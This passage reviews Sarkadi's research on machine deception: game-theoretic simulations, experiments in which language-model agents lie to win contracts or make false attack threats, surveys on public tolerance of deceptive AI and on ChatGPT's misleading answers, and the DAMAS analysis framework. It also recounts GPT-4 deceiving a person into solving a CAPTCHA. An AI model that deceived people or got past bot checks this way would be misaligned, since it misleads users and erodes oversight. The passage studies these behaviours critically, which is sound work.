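The payoff formulas suggest why. One ordinary cooperator among 99 peer enforcers earns about 0.0002 less than they do, but two among 98 each earn about 0.02 more than the enforcers, because questioning both of them lowers every enforcer's payoff. Perfect imitators abandon the first cooperator's strategy before it can spread. At *s* = 1,000, a gap of 0.0002 makes the choice of strategy nearly random, so a second cooperator often appears, others copy the pair, the enforcers dwindle and deceivers can return. Since no real population imitates perfectly, *s* = 1,000 seems the better guide to real populations.

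Even under perfect imitation, the outcome varied a lot. Enforcers averaged 74% of the population with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, so they must have been a minority in some runs.

Sarkadi and colleagues also warned that no regulation will work against highly skilled deceivers, and they connected this point to future AI. But both parts of the cost of deceiving contain the factor (1 − skill), so the cost is zero when skill is 1. Because the formula guarantees this result, the warning needs evidence from outside the simulation.

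The model also leaves out false accusations. Honest agents lose nothing when they are questioned, and interrogators never fine an honest agent by mistake. Sarkadi and colleagues were aware of the problem, since they discuss Othello, who mistook his wife's despair at being disbelieved for proof of her guilt. A reputation system run by its users would have to handle such mistakes as well as malicious reports.

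Higher fines reduced deception in every game with interrogators, but increased cooperation only when enforcers were present. With pool enforcers, the fine had to exceed 800, compared with a contribution of 1. However, raising deceivers' costs sometimes made deception more successful in a different simulation, described in Physics Today's *The cost and benefit of deception*. In that simulation, up to 36 million players on a grid each play against their four neighbours, and some are defectors who pay a fee to avoid detection.

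### Wary agents and deeper reasoning

Sarkadi (2024) returned to public goods games in *Self-Governing Hybrid Societies and Deception*, this time with agents whose ability to adapt is limited. Sarkadi wanted to know whether societies of humans and machines could withstand large-scale deceptive attacks, or would end in a "tragedy of the digital commons", where pollution and overuse ruin the shared stock of information. According to the summary in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026), the study found that cooperation recovers only if agents allow for possible deception when deciding how far to trust strangers.

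This is missing from the 2021 trust formula. It also seems to conflict with the 2019 model, in which scepticism led Ivan to a false belief, but scepticism probably means different things in the two models. Ivan believed the opposite of what it heard, while a wary agent in the later model only lowers its trust. Song and colleagues add that this kind of vigilance is mentally demanding, so an agent that can adapt only a little may not sustain it.

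*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) reintroduces some of the psychology. In its Evolutionary Deception Game, deceivers compete with investigators (earlier called interrogators), and agents on both sides vary in their order of theory of mind. Investigators come to dominate only when they reason one level deeper than the deceivers, while deceivers just have to match the investigators' level. First-order deceivers therefore call for second-order investigators, whose success pushes the deceivers to become second-order too, and the cycle repeats one level up. Population size and the strength of social learning also affect which strategy wins.

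The ℵ-IPOMDP checks are for an agent that has already fallen behind its opponent in orders of theory of mind and can only notice that something is wrong. It is uncertain whether real systems would move to higher orders at all. The game treats each order as a distinct step, but the language models in the previous section passed one false-belief story and failed others of the same length, so it is hard to say which order they reason at.

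### A game of rock, paper, scissors

Sarkadi and Lewis (2024), in *The Triangles of Dishonesty*, modelled lies, bullshit and deception separately, to find out when each could establish itself in a population. Their model of deception has three strategies: deceivers, truth-tellers who check nothing, and investigators, who are honest but pay to check what others say. Whatever one player gains from an encounter, the other loses:

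- A deceiver gains β − θ from a truth-teller.
- A truth-teller gains γ from an investigator, who has paid for a pointless check.
- A deceiver gains (γ − θ)(1 − ε) from an investigator, which is a loss if θ is larger than γ.

The benefit of fooling someone, β, is set at 0.5, and the cost of investigating, γ, is set at 0.25. The cost of deceiving is θ, and the penalty for exposure is ε. When θ is 0.4 and there is no penalty, deceivers beat truth-tellers by 0.1, truth-tellers beat investigators by 0.25, and investigators beat deceivers by 0.15. No strategy can take over permanently, so the population cycles among the three. If θ is below 0.25, deceivers beat both other strategies, and if it is above 0.5, truth-tellers do.

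In part of this range, raising the exposure penalty seems to reduce the deceiver's loss. At θ = 0.4, raising ε from 0 to 0.8 cuts the deceiver's loss to an investigator from 0.15 to 0.03. Song and colleagues found that higher penalties moved the population towards a mix of deceivers and investigators and did not stabilise truth-telling. One would expect this result from the formula, so it is not evidence that penalties fail in general.

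Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception becomes stable only when agents care about doing better than others, rather than just about their own payoff. Competitive deceivers will accept a loss to inflict a larger one, and Song and colleagues think they are probably impossible to deter. But deceivers flourished among simply self-interested agents in the 2021 games, so Sarkadi and Lewis's result may be specific to their game.

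Song and colleagues then used the game to test whether adding AI agents that always tell the truth would reduce deception. They placed 900 agents on networks, set θ at 0.4, and made some of the agents permanent truth-tellers or permanent investigators. The permanent truth-tellers backfired. On a square grid, when they made up 13% of the population, 85% of the remaining agents were deceivers. Permanent investigators worked much better. When they made up 29% of the population, 66% of the remaining agents told the truth. Both effects peaked at those shares and weakened above them.

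The rock-paper-scissors structure explains the reversal. Permanent truth-tellers give deceivers a constant supply of victims, while permanent investigators keep the number of deceivers low and so allow other agents to be honest. The network's layout also mattered. On scale-free networks, where a few agents have very many connections, permanent truth-tellers did the most damage when they made up just 2% of the population, with 89% of the other agents deceiving. The "AI" agents in this study differ from the others only in never changing strategy. They are no better at spotting lies or choosing whom to check, and a truthful assistant that also warned people about deceivers would be closer to an investigator.

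### Groups of language-model agents

Several experiments in 2026 put language models into groups where a model might gain by deceiving others. None tests Sarkadi's simulations directly, but they are relevant to three of the simulations' assumptions.

Agents move towards whatever earns more. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models competed for contracts across 50 scenarios. Each bidder had information about its real abilities, but the client, another language model, saw only the bidders' claims. Even without permission to deceive, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-bid sessions. Bidders then reviewed a session and rewrote their own instructions. When the direction of these changes was left to them, they became more deceptive. When the rules allowed deception, Qwen3-Max-Preview went from winning 12% of contracts to 56%, and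 its false claims increased.

This roughly supports the assumption, although the bidders learned from their own results rather than copying richer neighbours. Ying and colleagues go further and call deception "an evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace. Their design cannot show that, because each agent revised its instructions only once and there was no population for a rival strategy to invade. The client also could not check any claims, so the set-up most resembles game 2, where nobody catches deceivers.

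The simulations also assume that deceiving brings a reliable gain. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), however, found in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* that the amount and type of deception did not predict who won 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden "Impostors" kill their crewmates and try to avoid being voted out. All the players were copies of Llama 3.2, a model from 2024. Of the utterances that a second model classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened", and 2.2% were outright falsehoods. Players equivocated more in games with more ejections.

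In the 2021 game, a contribution is either true or false, never a vague statement that commits the speaker to nothing and reveals very little. A model of the crewmates and impostors would need that option. However, the figures may count some honest players' vagueness as deception, because the classifier worked from wording and labelled crewmates' speech as well as impostors'. Stronger models may also be better at lying.

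The third assumption is that deception depletes the shared resource. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which 20 copies of gpt-5-mini had factories and armies and shared a biosphere. The game ended for everyone if the biosphere ran out. Agents could announce whom they would attack next. Without permission to lie, 44% of announcements turned out false, compared with 65% with permission. In most of the false announcements, the agent threatened an attack and then either did not attack or attacked a different target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in no more than about 2% of cases.

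Allowing agents to lie did not damage the commons. In runs where agents could not see each other's records, the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40% to 46% when lying was allowed, and the share of agents surviving rose from 26% to 40%. In the 2021 game, by contrast, deception has to harm the pool because a false contribution is a missing one. These agents lied about attacks, which is separate from how much of the biosphere they used.

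Bhandary and colleagues also tried something like the Silk Road's forums, by showing agents how often each neighbour had kept its word. The overall rate of lying hardly changed, but more of the biosphere survived. When agents had no permission to lie, 54% of it was left with these records, compared with 40% without them. Across both permission settings, the share of runs ending in extinction fell from 13% to zero. A public record may therefore help a group without making its members more honest. The study came out of a five-day workshop and tested one small model, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

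Bhandary and colleagues counted an announcement as a lie whenever the agent's next action did not match it, so they may have counted some changes of mind as lies. For example, an agent that threatens a neighbour but decides not to attack after seeing it rearm has not deceived anyone under Sarkadi's definition.

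## Studies of public attitudes and the ethics of deceptive machines

Sarkadi has co-written two studies on questions that simulations cannot answer, such as whether people would tolerate a machine that deceives and whom they would blame for it. One asked Americans to judge imaginary machines that deceive as part of a job. The other asked ChatGPT users about misleading answers they had received.

### Deceiving on the job

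For *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) recruited 810 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these, 424 passed the attention checks and finished the survey. They all lived in the US, were 33 years old on average, and tended to rate themselves as somewhat religious and somewhat conservative.

Each participant read five short stories about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, a drug company's spokesperson and a government's spokesperson, all of whom deceive for someone else's benefit. In the marketing story, a machine never gives false information, but it realises that most people think a quarter is more than a third and uses this to make an offer look better than a competitor's.

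Sarkadi and colleagues varied whether the deceiver was a human or an AI, and whether the deception benefited the participant, fooled the participant for someone else's benefit, or involved only other people. Each participant saw only one of the six resulting versions. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how permissible the deceiver's behaviour was, how permissible it was to use the deceiver's services, how much they would trust the deceiver, and how willing they would be to acquire its services. They also divided responsibility among the deceiver, the beneficiary and, in the AI versions, the machine's makers.

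Participants judged humans and machines almost identically. Permissibility ratings differed by 0.02 points, and the results make a gap of more than about half a point unlikely on any of the first four measures. Sarkadi and colleagues describe acceptance as high but give no averages. Putting the sample's average characteristics into their regression equation gives a permissibility rating of about 7 out of 10, and similar ratings for trust and willingness to buy.

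They did not break the results down by story, so it is unclear whether people minded the government spokesperson more than the marketing expert. Other research suggests that such details matter. An article from the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) describes a study in which only 27.1% of respondents accepted a robot's lie to its human co-workers. When a cleaning robot hid that it could record video, 80.1% also blamed the house's owner or the robot's programmer.

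In the American survey, participants assigned the beneficiary about half a point less responsibility when the deceiver was an AI. Sarkadi and colleagues also write that participants held the AI less responsible than the human deceiver, but that difference was not statistically significant. Their regression table also does not support their statement that conservatives trusted deceivers more.

The ratings warrant caution. Participants who were more religious gave higher scores on all seven measures, including both permissibility and blame. This might reflect their beliefs, or some people may simply set every slider higher. Oddly, participants who imagined being deceived themselves were hardly less tolerant than those who read about strangers. Someone who had actually lost money to the marketing machine would probably mind more, and a ten-minute survey cannot reproduce that experience.

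The study is decent evidence that these participants did not hold machines to a stricter standard than people in these jobs, but it does not show how they would react to a real deception. Sarkadi and colleagues note that the sample was not representative even of the US, and that they did not test malicious deception on a large scale. The stories also presented the machine as knowing what it was doing, which is one of the hardest things to establish about a real system. Moreover, people may accept a practice that is wrong. HIDE Lab lists a longer version of the study from the same year, subtitled "Public Moral Perspectives on Deceptive AI".

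### Misleading answers from ChatGPT

Also in 2023, Xiao Zhan, Yifan Xu and Sarkadi published *Deceptive AI Ecosystems: The Case of ChatGPT*, which treated the chatbot as one part of a larger system. Sarkadi's *Deceptive AI and Society*, from the same year, describes such a system as a feedback loop in which people and machines influence each other, while regulation, business decisions, market behaviour and the way people talk about AI shape what both do. On this view, explaining why a chatbot misleads people requires knowing what its users expect and how companies present it, as well as testing the chatbot itself.

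*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), a follow-up by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, covers the users' side. The term "banal deception", which they took from the media scholar Simone Natale, refers to false beliefs that arise from the setting in which people use a technology, without the technology having any goal or any idea of what its users think. For example, a chatbot answers fluently and in the first person, so a user treats it like a knowledgeable acquaintance and does not check what it says. Designers can encourage this by exploiting people's mental shortcuts.

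The study began with a four-minute survey of 220 people in Britain and the US, recruited through the research platform Prolific. All of them had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had already noticed responses they considered deceptive, so the survey cannot show how common such responses are among users in general.

Participants chose from a list of problems that Zhan and colleagues had drawn up:

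| Problem | Share who had met it |
|---|---|
| Oversimplification | 54% |
| Outdated information | 47% |
| Factual inaccuracies | 40% |
| Misleading implications | 27% |
| Fabricated stories | 16% |

The paper's text gives the figure for outdated information as 42%, but its chart shows 104 of 220 people, which is 47%. Half had run into these problems when using ChatGPT for research. Afterwards, 54% kept using it as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Only 9% said they always checked its answers.

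When asked who was responsible, 50% chose ChatGPT's designers, 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose users. The abstract says that education affected these answers. However, that result appears only in the 2024 version, *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues), and is missing from the corrected table in the published paper.

In early 2024 the researchers interviewed 12 of the participants for about half an hour each. Many were most troubled by answers that were partly right. A marketing manager had asked for leading thinkers in the industry and received a list that mixed real people with invented ones. A solicitor admitted accepting answers on unfamiliar subjects as true. None of the 12 had suffered serious consequences, but eight had cut back on using ChatGPT for the kind of task it had got wrong.

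Nine of the 12 said that ChatGPT has no consciousness, does not deceive intentionally and so should not be held responsible. "It hasn't lied to me," said a robotics engineer. "I take it as incompetence." Eight people blamed the developers, five the company that runs the service and four the users. One, a civil servant, blamed ChatGPT alone.

The interviewees wanted ChatGPT to assess how certain it was and to check its sources before answering. Six liked the idea of independent fact-checking tools, though one pointed out that somebody would then have to check the tools. Others suggested basic training for users and more testing before release. All but one broadly favoured new laws, but several worried that governments would be too slow. These proposals are quite different from the decentralised punishment that did best in Sarkadi's 2021 simulation.

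### Does this count as deception?

Sarkadi's definition of deception requires intent and a further goal. Zhan and colleagues quote it and say that ChatGPT does not meet it, but they still call ChatGPT's behaviour deceptive because of its effect on users. Their survey is about deception in this looser sense.

Some of the answers may not count as deception even in the looser sense. The most common complaint was about oversimplified explanations, which can be true and need not leave anyone with a false belief. The figures also omit successful deception, because people could report only what they had noticed. The survey is probably best read as a study of how users respond to errors they have caught.

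Another party in the ecosystem could still be a deceiver. Zhan and colleagues argue in the 2024 version that language models have no incentive to deceive, but poorly regulated organisations do. A company that advertised a chatbot as reliable to sell subscriptions, while believing it was not, would fit Sarkadi's definition. The study collected no evidence about what any company believed or intended, so this remains an argument about incentives.

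Their claim that language models lack the reasoning, planning and theory of mind needed for real deception now seems weaker. The 2023 survey *AI Deception* describes how GPT-4 persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots, by pretending to be a human with impaired vision. The false belief served GPT-4's goal of getting past the test, and the language-model bidders in the previous section likewise lied to win contracts. "Banal deception" is a reasonable description of an invented reference in an essay, but it no longer covers everything language models do.

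### When might deception be acceptable?

Sarkadi does not oppose all machine deception. His ethical writing, including *Deceptive AI and Society*, covers its possible benefits as well as its dangers. The dangers include machines that invent their own reasons and methods for deceiving people, and the pollution of shared information.

Sarkadi and colleagues cite several possible benefits of machine deception. In one experiment, bots that hid that they were bots got people to cooperate more, while bots that disclosed it did worse than humans. Other researchers have suggested that deception could help teams of people and robots in search and rescue, or nudge people into treating each other better. Philosopher Alistair Isaac and computer scientist Will Bridewell argue that an ethical machine would have to distinguish prosocial goals from malicious ones. It would judge a deception by its consequences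 and the relevant social norms instead of following a fixed ban on lying.

This position has some difficulties. The cooperative bots worked only while people did not know they were dealing with bots, so the benefit might disappear once such bots became widely known. Sarkadi and colleagues also cite evidence that well-meant lies make people trust the liar's kindness more but the liar's integrity less. The roboticists Noel and Amanda Sharkey would judge deception by the harm it does to society, regardless of what the deceiver or beneficiary gains. By that standard, the marketing machine looks worse than it did to the survey's participants, because the company profits at the expense of every customer who misreads the offer.

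A panel at the 2020 workshop had already discussed who should be responsible for a deceptive machine. Sarkadi and colleagues draw on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who places responsibility with whoever has the power to decide who may deceive. That would usually mean companies and regulators, and designers to the extent that they have a say. One of the ChatGPT interviewees doubted that they do, saying the platform decides how the system works and developers have no control over it.

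### Understanding first

One objection to Sarkadi's research is that a good model of a deceiver could help someone build a deceptive machine, a problem HIDE Lab recognises. In *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sarkadi replies that people need to understand how deceptive agents interact with humans and each other before they can make informed decisions about developing or deploying them. Meanwhile, the design of AI agents may keep advancing whether or not anyone can explain the deception that results.

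This is a good reply for most of the work so far. The programmer has to supply the 2019 model with the target's beliefs and level of trust, and the agents in the population simulations cannot say anything. A fraudster would learn little from either. Language models have also learned to deceive without Sarkadi's models, so keeping his secret would have prevented very little.

The "understanding first" reply becomes weaker as the models get closer to real people. A program that could predict which true statement would mislead a particular person would be as useful for misleading that person as for protecting them. The reply also leaves unclear how much understanding is enough and what researchers should keep to themselves. Sarkadi sets conditions for building deceptive AI, including transparency and alignment with human values. But a machine that is transparent to its target cannot deceive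 it, so it presumably has to be transparent to someone else, such as a regulator.

Bodies with an interest in defence and intelligence have supported some of this research. For example, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the office of the UK government's chief science adviser on national security supported the 2023 survey through a fellowship scheme for the UK intelligence community. The funding is not evidence that anyone has used the research to deceive. Defence and intelligence organisations have good reasons to want help with detecting deception, but they also practise it. Sarkadi describes interrogators who pretend to know more than they do so that a suspect will confirm it. Because the same model can be used to detect deception or to deceive, a promise that the research is for defence is hard to verify from the published papers.

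### DAMAS

Sarkadi's 2024 paper mainly proposes DAMAS, a multi-agent framework for analysing deception. Sarkadi objects that most AI research isolates one aspect of deception, such as the logic of lying or the best strategy in a game. DAMAS would combine these aspects in one system that intelligence analysts could use without being AI experts.

Analysts try to find the explanation that best fits the evidence. In a standard technique, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, they list the possible explanations and test each one against every item of evidence. Sarkadi says this is tedious and mentally demanding, and wants software to take over much of it.

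DAMAS would have three main parts:

- **Models of interactions** would represent what each agent believes, wants and thinks about the others, much as the 2019 model does. They would also cover counter-deception, in which the target pretends to have been fooled.
- **Models of populations** would cover groups of deceivers or targets, like the simulations in the previous section.
- **Explanation tools** would turn what happens in the models into stories and connect those stories to evidence. They would use a method from Floris Bex, who studies reasoning about evidence in criminal cases.

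Suppose a shipping company reports that its vessel is in port, but a satellite image shows it at sea. An analyst using DAMAS might proceed roughly as follows:

1. AI researchers provide models of the people involved, including what each of them could have known.
2. The analyst runs different versions. In one, the captain lies to hide a detour. In another, the company honestly repeats an old position.
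3. The software turns each run into a story with a chain of causes.
4. It looks for evidence that supports or contradicts each part. A message showing that the company had received the ship's new position before making its report would count against the honest mistake.
5. The analyst questions the software about the stories and picks the one that explains the evidence best. If none does, the researchers revise the models.

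The last two steps are the most valuable, because they would force an analyst to state the evidence for claiming that somebody intended to deceive. Sarkadi also wants the tools to separate deliberate from banal deception. But a model in which the captain lies can show only that a lie would explain the facts, not that the real captain intended to deceive.

Sarkadi's hope that DAMAS could "ensure bias-free intelligence analysis" is too optimistic, because every story would depend on the assumptions of the model behind it, as the 2019 model's result about scepticism did. Sarkadi acknowledges that biased theories would lead to errors and suggests that comparing stories with outside evidence could expose them. A fluent story might also persuade an analyst more than its evidence warrants. The storytelling agents would model what the analyst knows to explain things efficiently, a skill that a deceiver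 also needs.

The proposal is closely related to "Enhancing deception analysis with storytelling AI", Sarkadi's project under the intelligence community fellowship scheme. HIDE Lab says its research explores how to generate narratives about complex multi-agent systems to help analysts find the best explanation.

Little of DAMAS seems to exist yet. Sarkadi labelled the paper a work in progress, described what the framework could do "if developed", and reported no prototype or trial with analysts. HIDE Lab's publications up to 2026 include no DAMAS system, though Rasa4JaCa (2025), which connects multi-agent systems to chatbot software, might serve as a component. Other researchers had already built argument-based tools for intelligence analysts by 2015, so at least the argument-based part of DAMAS is feasible.

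### Deception as one problem among several

By late 2026 researchers were treating deception as part of a wider problem with AI agents that act on people's behalf. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), which Sarkadi co-wrote, discusses an AI assistant that runs someone's calendar and email. Other people might lie to the assistant about when they are free. The assistant might also steer its user's decisions by choosing what to tell them, without saying anything false.

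Mirsky and colleagues say that researchers must distinguish unreliability from strategic deception. Most of the problems in the ChatGPT survey would count as unreliability, which is also how the robotics engineer saw them. Unreliability and strategic deception need different remedies. Mirsky and colleagues suggest addressing unreliability by tying an agent's expressions of confidence to evidence of how well it performs the task. This would succeed if people relied on the agent and checked it at the right times, whether or not they liked the agent.

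Suggested defences against strategic deception include reputation systems, the ℵ-IPOMDP checks and rules under which agents gain most by being honest. Such rules would reduce the need to catch lies afterwards. Each method relies on assumptions about what the agents want, know and can do, and Mirsky and colleagues warn that these assumptions may fail when an agent misreads language or a tool behaves unexpectedly. They want studies with people to find out how users respond, and they treat the 2023 survey's question of whether an agent may lie for its user as a separate moral question.
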